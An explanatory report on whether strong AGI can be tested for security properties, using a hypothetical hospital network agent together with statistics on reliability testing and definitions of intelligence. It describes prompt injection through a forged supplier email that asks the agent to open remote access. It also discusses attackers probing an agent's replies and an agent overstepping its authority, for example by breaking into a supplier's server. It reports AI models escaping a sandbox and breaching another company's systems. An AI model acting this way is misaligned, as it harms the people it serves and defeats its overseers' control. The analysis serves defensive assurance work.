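# Could strong artificial general intelligence be tested for the properties needed to secure systems?

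## What is being asked, and which properties matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess. On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, ended a press briefing about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

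A week after the briefing, the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which has its own research conference and journal, added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because of the word "general".

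Definitions of AGI disagree, and Huang himself had used at least two. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that his September post did not mention this criterion. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he and his company have also defined AGI as a system that passes professional and standardised examinations with top marks. A system could pass every examination without ever founding a company. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves somebody to decide what counts as valuable. Astra launched with strong benchmark results, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which ran one of the tests, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI'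 as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) had already pointed out that when a goal is underspecified, nobody can refute the claim to have reached it.

In this report, strong AGI means an AI system whose general problem-solving ability is comparable to a human's. This definition covers both breadth and level of ability, which Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats as independent: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The term resembles "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's name for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind and understand things. Strong AGI, however, refers only to what a system can do, and leaves open whether it understands or experiences anything.

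### Two roles and a hospital network

Securing a system means protecting its data, functions and availability from people or programs that try to subvert them. Strong AGI could matter for this in two roles.

One is the defender, which finds weaknesses in other systems, repairs them and fights off intruders. Current models already do this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had used Astra to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems and then to help fix them. His interviewer mentioned a point OpenAI engineers had made at the security conference Black Hat, that a defender has to keep everything running while fighting an attack, whereas an attacker does not mind breaking things.

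The other role is as a component, which runs inside a larger system and has access to some of it. A component can be attacked, and it can also misbehave unprompted. In July 2026, according to Axios's report on the launch, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

Suppose a hospital hands the upkeep of its computer network to a strong AGI working as an agent, meaning that it carries out actions as well as answering questions. Patient records, laboratory machines, the pharmacy's stock system and the pumps that dose drugs all depend on this network. The agent reads error logs, help-desk requests and emails from suppliers. It installs updates and can cut off a machine that looks infected. It defends the network when it hunts for an intruder, but it is also always a component of the network.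 It is the most valuable component for an intruder to capture, because it holds an administrator's password to everything else.

The agent will eventually face a fault or an attack that no manual describes, such as malware that exploits an unpublished flaw or a scanner update that conflicts with a twenty-year-old pharmacy database. Ordinary automation can handle the problems that manuals do describe. The hospital would want strong AGI for the rest, so the agent must be able to solve problems that neither the hospital nor the developer foresaw.

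Securing systems also requires doing routine work reliably. An agent may be able to trace an ingenious attack and still be unreliable, for example if it forgets to restart the server that prints drug labels.

Another property is resistance to manipulation, which means that no outside message, however phrased, can get the agent to act against the network it maintains. Much of what the agent reads comes from outside. For example, an email from a supplier's hijacked account might contain a sentence meant for the agent, asking it to open remote access tonight because the technicians need it.

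Keeping to authorised limits is a separate property, because an agent can overstep them even when no one is attacking it. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) distinguishes authority, which is what an agent may do and may require of others, from capability, which is what it is in a position to do. The hospital agent's password opens every patient's file, but its job gives it no reason to read any of them. Breaking into the supplier's server might be the quickest way to trace the hijacked account, but the agent still must not do it. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters at the Astra briefing that models which act more autonomously need more trust, so the company had taken care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended. She was describing an aim of the training, and a test would have to show whether the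 training worked.

All of this has to last, because the hospital will examine the agent before it goes live and then depend on it for years, while attackers study it, its store of notes grows and the developer replaces the underlying model. Instructions that helped one model may hamper its successor. Brockman told Stratechery that a number of the written instructions OpenAI had painstakingly built up to guide its models now make Astra perform worse. A hospital that upgraded the model and kept its old instructions would therefore be running a combination that nobody had tried.

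These requirements conflict with each other, so the hospital needs an agent that meets all of them. Sifakis distinguishes transient goals, which an agent achieves once and can then set aside, from invariant goals, which it must respect at every moment. Installing tonight's update is a transient goal, while never exposing patient records is an invariant one. An agent that switched off the whole network would expose no records but would be useless, and an agent that pursued only the updates might expose every record.

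### What a test consists of

In an earlier paper, Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, set out the parts of a test in a form general enough to cover a flight controller, a vaccine trial or a chatbot. There is a system S, and there is a context C in which it runs and through which the tester reaches it. The tester supplies an input x and observes an output y, so that

y = C[S](x).

A property P(x, y) is true when the output y is acceptable for the input x. A generator supplies test cases, each a particular input t, and the system responds to each with a run r. An oracle, which may be a program or a human expert, judges whether P(t, r) is true.

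For the hospital, a test case might be a forged email and the state of the network when the email arrives. The run is everything the agent does next. The oracle could be a script that looks for newly opened remote connections, and the verdict is a pass if the script finds none.

The tester examines C[S], the system as embedded in particular surroundings, so a verdict reached in a replica of the hospital's network carries over to the real one only so far as the replica resembles it in the ways that matter. Sifakis similarly argues that billions of simulated miles are no evidence that a self-driving car is safe until someone has shown how simulated miles relate to real ones. He adds that P should cover timing as well as content. A correct decision to isolate an infected machine, for example, does little good once the infection has spread.

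The oracle also limits which properties can be tested. P can only relate things the tester can observe, and the oracle needs criteria that are unambiguous and can be justified. "No patient file was opened" meets that standard because the tester can check an access log. "The agent acted sensibly" does not meet it until somebody specifies what sensible conduct would have been. Sifakis argues that no experiment can detect understanding, citing Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who does not know Chinese answers questions in it by following rules. This matters little for the hospital, since every property on its list concerns conduct.

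In black-box testing, the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Verification instead uses a model of the system to prove that a property holds in every case the model covers. An engineer can verify the hospital's firewall, the filter that decides which machines may exchange data. Its rules form a finite list with an exact meaning, so a program can work out whether any message from the visitors' wireless network could reach a drug pump, without sending any messages.

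Current AI systems are built on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on very large numbers of numerical parameters set by training. In principle, one could derive a model of such a network from its structure by following input values through each layer. Sifakis wrote in 2023 that the network's nonlinear functions and complexity make it impossible in practice to derive a usable model, leaving only black-box testing. His 2026 article maintains that position, stating that engineers trust traditional systems because they can prove properties of those systems, and that they have no such proof for AI components.

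### What one success or one failure can settle

How much the hospital can learn from black-box testing depends on the logical form of the claim it wants to test. A single success can establish an existence claim. For example, if the agent closes a flaw that nobody had published, this shows that it can close that flaw, even if it fails later. A universal claim, such as "no message makes the agent open remote access to a stranger", covers every case. One failure refutes it, and no finite number of successes proves it when the cases are unlimited.

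| Property | Example in the hospital | Form of the claim | What testing can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving unforeseen problems | The agent closes an unpublished flaw | Existence, for each problem taken singly | One genuine success establishes it for that problem |
| Reliability | Routine updates leave the pharmacy working | Universal if no failure is tolerable, otherwise a claim about how often failures occur | One failure refutes the strict version; the looser one is a matter of statistics |
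| Resistance to manipulation | No message makes the agent admit an intruder | Universal | One failure refutes it |
| Keeping to authorised limits | The agent never reads patients' files | Universal | One failure refutes it |
| Persistence after deployment | The other four still hold after years of use and several upgrades | Universal, over a future that has not happened | One later failure refutes it |

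The top row is less straightforward than it looks, because success on one problem shows only the ability to solve that problem, and strong AGI is supposed to be general. Sifakis proposes the replacement test: a system S1 can replace a system S2 at a task if S1 succeeds on every input on which S2 succeeds. If S2 is the hospital's human administrator, the claim that an agent is "as good as a human" becomes a universal one. The standard is severe, since a single case that the administrator would have handled and the agent does not is enough to refute the claim, however many cases the agent handles better. A looser standard would be fairer, but someone would have to decide which problems count and how much weight to give each.

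Even so, passing is the informative result in a test of ability, while failing is the informative result in a test of security. Sifakis remarks that failing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, proves nothing and that only passing is relevant. But if a team spends a month sending the hospital agent forged emails without success, it has learned only that those emails do not work.

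His claim that testing can falsify safety and security properties but never establish them follows from the definitions. A safety property is a statement that the system will never reach certain bad states, and a security property is a statement that it withstands attacks on the integrity, privacy and availability of what it holds. S satisfies such a property if P(t, r) is true for every test case t and every corresponding run r. A single "false" verdict therefore disproves the claim that S satisfies the property. But a test campaign produces only finitely many verdicts, so even if all of them are "true", an untested case could still violate the property.

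Two routes could close that gap. The first is to test every case, which works for some devices. A circuit with ten on-off inputs and no memory has 1,024 possible inputs, and a machine can quickly try them all. Sifakis limits exhaustive black-box testing to systems like this, which have no memory and a finite set of inputs. The hospital agent has a memory, so its response to today's email may depend on last month's tickets. A test case for the agent is therefore a whole history of inputs, and there is no limit to how long a history can be.

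The other route is to argue that the untested cases are like the tested ones. Engineers do this constantly, and Sifakis includes it in his framework. If the property does not distinguish between two test cases, the tester may treat them as equivalent and run only one. This rule fails for neural networks because they are prone to adversarial examples, which are inputs the network gets wrong even though they are altered so slightly that the oracle cannot distinguish them from the originals. The agent might reject a forged email but obey a reworded version that any human reader would take to mean the same thing. Sifakis thinks testers could relax the rule if someone found statistical criteria for what causes such failures.

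He accepts testing as evidence for some systems. He considers test results conclusive for a flight controller with a mathematical model, because the model can be used to determine which cases represent which others. He accepts statistical evidence for a vaccine trial, because researchers know how to draw a representative sample of a population. But he found that testing could provide no objective evidence for a system like ChatGPT, since nobody could specify the right relation between prompts and answers or say what a representative sample of language would be. That conclusion is too broad for the hospital's purposes. An access log shows whether the agent opened a file, whatever the language of the request, so part of P is definite, although the problem of choosing a representative sample remains.

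One could fairly object that nobody has verified the human administrator either. Hospitals hire people based on interviews and references, which are fairly informal black-box tests. Sifakis partly answers this objection in his 2026 article, where he argues that a human agent can be held to account and bears the consequences of what he does, and that current AI systems meet neither condition. The rest of the answer is that the same AI failure could occur at many hospitals. An administrator who falls for a forged email is one person in one hospital, but many hospitals could be running copies of the same agent, and an email that fools one copy would probably fool the others.

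## What can a limited number of tests show about a property that must always hold?

A hospital cannot test an agent on every case, but if the agent passes every test and the tests resemble real use, the hospital can infer an upper limit on how often the agent fails.

Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that n trials all come out clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a long clean run very surprising, and statisticians usually discard any value that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the solution of

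(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the drug could still be causing strokes in up to one patient in 100. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and for how long. The hospital should ask the same about its oracle, because if the script checks only for newly opened remote connections, 300 clean runs are no evidence that the agent left patients' files alone.

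The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the method is over repeated use. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 3/n will still get through n trials without a failure about one time in twenty. A hospital that finds this too risky can ask for 99% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for any confidence level.

For an agent that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. After t hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/t per hour. Sifakis (2026) writes that safety-critical tasks require a rate of around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours, which he considers impossible for AI components at present. Showing that rate by testing would take about 3×10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

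| Clean running time | 95% upper limit on failures per hour |
|---|---|
| One machine for a month | 4×10⁻³ |
| One machine for a year | 3.4×10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 machines for a year | 3.4×10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 machines for 34 years | 10⁻⁸ |

A rate this low is reasonable if 5,000 hospitals run the agent, because together they accumulate about 44 million hours a year. At 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, they would see about one failure every two years. If their only evidence were one year without a failure on one machine, the limit would allow up to 15,000 failures a year.

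### Attempts to shorten the wait

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, studied this problem for programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors. Software does not wear out, so a program either contains a given fault or it does not. But its inputs are unpredictable, so its failures appear random and the usual statistics apply. The paper considers a requirement of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

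Testers can try to shorten the wait by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the probability they needed, 2.78×10⁻¹⁵ per input, which it reached after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. This estimate assumes that the line stays straight across eleven orders of magnitude for which there are no data.

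Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. Testers can measure each version's failure rate in a reasonable time. But if the versions don't fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate, the chance of a system failure within an hour could be anything up to about one in a hundred.

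Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The experiment could show this because the programs were unreliable enough to fail during it. For programs reliable enough to be of interest, shared failures might occur once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably miss them. A hospital that had three AI agents vote on every action would face the same difficulty, since it would have to show that hardly any email fools two of them at once.

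Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. The hospital agent could be such a system. Suppose it faces one consequential decision an hour, and a replica of the network can stage one a minute. A thousand copies could run 300 million trials in about seven months. Computing time would no longer be the obstacle, but someone would still have to devise 300 million realistic and independent hospital situations, and an oracle would have to judge every response. Butler and Finelli point out that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it.

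Other specialists in software reliability agreed with them, including Bev Littlewood, whom they quote. He had written that even if a system reached such a level, nobody could confirm it in an acceptable time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 paper on the subject by Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini when it discusses IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

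### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Everything so far has assumed that inputs arrive in use as they did in the tests. An attacker has no reason to oblige.

Suppose the hospital's testers send the agent 9,000 forged emails and none of them works. The rule of three leaves a success rate of 3/9,000, or one in 3,000, still possible. An attacker who sends 10,000 emails of the same kind, each independently having that chance, gets at least one through with probability

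1 − (1 − 1/3,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

Sending 10,000 emails costs almost nothing, so a result that looks excellent as a percentage is compatible with a near-certain break-in.

This attacker also guesses blindly and learns nothing from his failures. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who tries them at random needs about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, he needs at most 40. An agent's replies can help an attacker in the same way, for example when the agent refuses one request outright but asks a follow-up question about another.

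The failure rate p is an average over inputs, weighted by how often the test generator produces each one. Suppose one odd sentence always makes the agent open remote access, and the sentence appears in one in a trillion ordinary supplier emails. The agent would almost never fail this way on ordinary email, but an attacker who discovers the sentence can make it fail every time. An upper bound on p therefore doesn't limit how often a determined attacker succeeds, however many more tests of the same kind the agent passes.

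The number of responses in a test can also overstate how many situations it covers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) generated 9,000 responses from each model, but from only 90 prompts. Repetition is useful because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and the paper multiplies the measured failure probability by the expected number of queries to estimate how many failures users will meet. But even if none of the responses had failed, and the 90 prompts were a random sample of what users write, by the rule of three up to one in thirty of users' prompts could still be of a kind that fails every time.

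Zero results published by AI developers have similar problems. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) collected zero and near-zero results from several companies' reports. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and Google counted a challenge as solved if Gemini succeeded in any of between 5 and 30 attempts. None of these totals can be used directly as n, the number of independent trials, in 3/n. The paper adds that a 0% reported without a total may not even mean that no events occurred, since the developer could have rounded down. The paper used the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

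### Why passing one case does not cover its neighbours

Engineers can group equivalent inputs and test a few from each group, so they do not usually rely on random sampling alone. If a firewall rule blocks addresses 1 to 200, an engineer who has read the rule can try addresses 1, 200 and 201 and be confident about the rest.

For ordinary software, testers also measure structural coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. Bugs can easily go unnoticed in a branch that no test has run. In a neural network this measure is nearly worthless, because almost every input passes through the same short sequence of arithmetic operations. One email to the hospital agent might run practically all of the model's code, and a good answer differs from a disastrous one only in the numbers passing through that code.

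Adversarial examples, whose changes are too slight for the oracle to notice, also defeat the division into classes. Sifakis requires a sound test method to be reproducible, meaning that two test sets that explore the relevant behaviour equally well should produce similar scores. If the hospital agent is a neural network, two teams could test it with emails that every human reader considers equivalent and reach opposite verdicts.

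The rule of three still holds, because it needs random samples but does not assume that similar inputs get similar results. However, the hospital cannot use a few hundred well-chosen tests in place of millions. This is a bigger problem when there is an attacker, who can start from an email that the agent correctly rejected and try similar versions to find one that works.

If testers cannot list the classes in advance, they can still estimate the chance that the next run will show a new one. The Good-Turing method, which statisticians use for problems such as estimating how many species a survey has missed, does this by counting the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. If 1,000 runs of the agent produce 12 kinds of failure that occur once each, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 12 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing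 of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the testers check it. An ordinary bound holds only for a number of tests fixed beforehand, and loses its guarantee if the testers keep checking and stop when they like the result. The new bound would help the hospital decide when further testing is no longer finding new kinds of failure, but it does not cover what an attacker will find, because the attacker's inputs do not come from the same source as the testers'.

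### Which security claims can evidence correct?

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that a break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the protection has to last into the future and a flaw may not have come to light yet. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that record does not refute the claim that somebody will one day guess the password.

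Evidence can therefore refute the claim that a set of security measures is sufficient, but not the claim that a particular measure is necessary. One successful attack shows that the measures are not enough. Showing that a measure is unnecessary would require a system that lacks it and is nevertheless secure, and no observation can establish that a system is secure. New attacks can thus add measures to the list, but no observation can remove one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. Following it for 100 accounts would mean memorising 4,525 random bits, which is as hard as memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

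The hospital's rules for its agent could accumulate in the same way. After one incident, the hospital might require a technician to approve every update, and after another, it might forbid the agent to open attachments. A year without incidents would not prove that either rule was unnecessary, so the hospital would keep both. Eventually, the agent may be unable to do the work the hospital wanted it for.

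Herley says his conclusion applies only to claims without a time limit or stated conditions. "Somebody will guess this password" becomes refutable once it includes a date. He recommends stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, then comparing systems with and without it. For example, the hospital could claim that without the ban on attachments, a particular team of testers will get in within a month, and the claim would be wrong if the team failed.

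Such comparisons are not always conclusive. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a fair comparison would need millions of users over several years. Attackers may also ignore a weakness because they have found an easier way in, so the absence of harm does not show that the weakness is harmless.

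Part of what Herley describes is true of any universal claim, because a limited number of observations cannot prove it. Herley and van Oorschot use the old example "all swans are white" in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. The general laws of physics cannot be proved this way either, yet people still rely on them to design aeroplanes. Security claims differ because attackers study defences and look for what they miss, so a long record without failures is weaker evidence for a security claim than for a law of physics.

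*Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a more constructive view, arguing that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. Each successful attack exposes a faulty claim, and researchers replace it with a better one. This is a persuasive account of how a field improves, but it does little to help a hospital whose systems are breached in one of those attacks.

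### Claims that a hospital could defend

Since testing cannot establish that no message will ever manipulate the agent, the hospital could make a narrower claim, that the agent resists manipulation by an attacker who can send emails and read the replies but has no password, no copy of the model and no accomplice on the staff. Cryptographers also limit their claims, proving a method secure on the assumption that, for example, no attacker can solve a certain mathematical problem in a feasible time. Herley notes that such an assumption is falsifiable, because one successful attack would show it to be wrong.

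A security result is hard to interpret without a stated attacker. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* examined 24 security claims from 12 studies of schemes that derive secret keys from biological material or data, and found none fully supported. A common reason was that the studies had not defined an attacker. Several studies offered randomness tests as evidence of strength, but an attacker might still be able to reproduce a key that looks random.

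Showing that a system resists one specified kind of attacker does not show that it resists another. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was choosing a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, one candidate, DFC, came with proofs of security against certain forms of attack. *Status Report on the First Round* records that other researchers then attacked reduced versions of DFC by methods outside the proofs' mathematical model. DFC's designers conceded that provable security was not a cure-all outside its domain, but maintained that it added something to the design. Similarly, a model of an attacker who only sends emails does not cover one who bribes a hospital technician.

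Evidence from before the tests can also count. The hospital may know how the developer built the agent and how earlier versions behaved. Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine such knowledge with test results, and also shows how much of the work it has to do. Suppose the hospital begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t clean hours, the probability that the next s hours will also be clean is

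t/(t + s).

One clean year therefore gives only an even chance of a second. To reach 99% for the coming year, the hospital would need 99 clean years or equally strong prior knowledge. Tests barely help to distinguish between very low rates. A clean year on one machine is less than 1% more probable if the true rate is 10⁻⁸ an hour than if it is a hundred times higher. Anyone who believes the lower figure after such a year must have believed it already, and would need other good reasons for doing so.

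An operating record can cover many more hours than laboratory tests. A thousand hospitals accumulate almost nine million hours in a year, and if none of those hours includes a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 3.4×10⁻⁷ an hour. This is useful evidence about routine reliability, but the limit is still 34 times the target. The evidence also depends on each hospital noticing its failures, and it describes the model that was running at the time. When the developer replaces that model, the hospitals need to justify applying the old record to the new one. The record is weaker evidence of resistance to manipulation, because it may only show that no capable attacker has tried yet.

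Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to break the system, makes up for some of this. It samples the inputs that attackers would look for, and it can measure how much work a break-in takes. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, describes an early experiment at Chalmers University in Sweden. Researchers there reasoned that a system is more secure if it takes more effort to break into. They had no data from real intruders, so they had students attack a system. The times to a breach seemed to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. Under that distribution, twelve hours of attack would produce at least one breach about 95% of the time.

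A hospital can use a figure like this. If skilled testers with good tools spend 500 hours on the agent and fail, the hospital has reason to think that attackers with the same skills, tools and patience would struggle too. Repairing each weakness the testers do find may make the next attacker's work harder. Herley accepts that probabilities become useful if we assume realistic limits on what attackers know and can spend. But the testers' hours measure the work of finding an attack, and reusing one takes far less. If someone finds an email that works after 600 hours, and 1,000 hospitals run the same agent, the work comes to 36 minutes per hospital.

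## Can general problem-solving ability be defined so that a test could detect it?

The hospital cannot tell from one repaired fault whether its agent will handle the next, so a test of general ability needs a range of problems. Since 1950, researchers have chosen and weighted those problems in very different ways.

### Holding a conversation

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed a test in which a judge chooses the problems. The judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He can ask about anything, and in Turing's sample conversation he asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. Turing set no pass mark, but he predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes.

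The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one is intelligent. His example was a machine that stores every sensible conversation short enough to fit into the test. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. The machine passes the test, although its programmers did all the thinking beforehand. In a later chapter, Block classed Turing's proposal as a behaviourist definition, one that refers only to what a system does.

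The objection proves that passing a finite conversation test does not logically imply general ability. This matters even to someone who cares only about what a system can do, because Block's machine can solve any problem its programmers covered, but if they prepared for only an hour of conversation, it cannot reply after that. A tester who sees only that hour cannot distinguish it from a system that could continue.

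Nobody could build such a machine, however. Suppose the judge types 100 words in all, and ten different words would make sense at each point. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Course notes on Podchaser quote Block's reply that the machine need only be logically possible, because behaviourists were analysing a concept. The objection in the notes is that any real lookalike would be finite, so some situation would expose it. Block's reply is a good defence of his point about definitions, but a hospital is choosing between machines that exist.

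For those machines, a limit on memory makes a conversation test much more informative. Suppose a machine can store 10¹² answers, and the tester picks problems at random from 10¹⁸. At most one problem in a million has a stored answer, so the chance that the machine can look up all the answers to ten problems is at most 10⁻⁶⁰. A machine that gets all ten right has almost certainly worked some of them out. But this doesn't show that it can solve many kinds of problem, because the problems might all be of one kind. For example, there are 10¹⁸ pairs of numbers with up to nine digits, and a simple calculator program can multiply any of them.

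Sifakis also notes that the questions and answers in a conversation test could in principle fit into a finite table. He thinks tasks involving physical quantities avoid this problem because they have infinitely many possible inputs. This distinction is weaker than it looks, since a digital sensor can report only finitely many values and every test ends. A test keeps a machine from relying on a table by having far more possible cases than the machine could store. Sifakis adds that if a fixed set of questions distinguishes machines from people, a developer can always change the machine's answers to those questions, so the tester needs new ones.

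### Taking over somebody's job

Sifakis's replacement test, in which S1 must succeed wherever S2 does, has a formal version. With both systems in the same context C and under the same success criterion P, S1 can replace S2 if

∀t ∈ Dom(x): P(t, C[S2](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S1](t)).

Dom(x) is the set of possible inputs, ∀ means "for every" and ⇒ means "implies". S1 may also succeed where S2 fails. The two systems are equivalent if they satisfy P on exactly the same inputs. Turing's test is a special case in which one system is a person, the other is a machine, the inputs are questions and P is the judge's criteria.

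The formula assumes that each system has one fixed response to each input. But a hospital administrator might solve a problem on Monday morning and fail to solve it at the end of a night shift, and a language model can also give different answers to the same input. So in practice, the hospital would have to compare success rates.

It would also need to write down P. This is easy for restoring a backup. Every file must match its original, and the pharmacy must be working again within, say, thirty minutes. P is harder to write down when an intruder has reached the machine that controls the drug pumps during an operation. Disconnecting the machine would stop the intruder, but the surgical team would lose control of the pumps. The right decision depends on the state of the operation, how likely the intruder is to do harm, and how the hospital weighs the two dangers. Experienced administrators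 could disagree about it afterwards even if they knew all the facts.

Unforeseen problems are even harder to test for, because nobody can write a criterion for a fault before knowing what it is. The hospital can instead describe the outcome it wants, in which patient care continues, no records leave the network and the backups stay intact. That would cover many faults nobody has imagined, but an agent that saved the network by breaking into a supplier's server would also pass, unless someone had thought to forbid this.

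Sifakis extends the test to groups of systems that work together, and warns that agents can interact badly even when each does its own job correctly. The hospital agent might restart a scanner whenever it stops responding, while the manufacturer's maintenance agent takes the scanner offline after any unexpected restart. Each agent could pass a replacement test alone, but together they would keep the scanner out of use.

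A replacement test covers one task. Sifakis holds that calling one system smarter than another is meaningless without specifying the tasks and criteria. For artificial general intelligence, he suggests a characteristic set of tasks that require human skills, but he doesn't list the tasks.

### Averaging over every possible environment

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) explains why a definition that includes all tasks, to avoid choosing among them, cannot require a system to solve every one. Some problems have no general method of solution, such as deciding for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, and excluding them would determine what "general" means. Giving every task equal weight doesn't help either, because all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable relation between inputs and outputs. For example, across all possible sequences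 of coin tosses, counted equally, every method of predicting the next toss is right half the time.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), avoided this result by giving simpler environments more weight. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over environments μ.

The agent π is a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one whose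 shortest program is 30 bits.

The definition requires success across an enormous range of environments and does not refer to people. But nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K for every case. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string of complexity greater than a million bits. This is a contradiction, because a string that a short program can print has low complexity. A tester who searches for longer may find a shorter program for an environment, but generally won't know whether a still shorter one exists.

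The weights are also a poor fit for the hospital. If the shortest program that simulates the hospital's network is a million bits long, failing completely on that network would lower the agent's score by at most 2^(−1,000,000). The hospital therefore could not tell from even a very high score how well the agent would perform on its network.

K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless in many theoretical uses. Here, however, a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

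Suppose someone modifies an ordinary reference machine so that the one-digit program "0" produces an environment that rewards only an agent that never acts. The new machine can still run every old program with a hundred 1s added to the front. The environment produced by "0" now has a weight of one half, and all the others together have at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an agent that never acts gets almost the highest possible score.

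In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that with an unlucky choice of reference machine, even AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, can score close to the minimum on universal intelligence. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Excluding such contrived machines would be a reasonable response, but researchers have not agreed on a rule for telling them from natural ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related criticism when they list universal intelligence among the definitions that present value judgements as purely technical matters.

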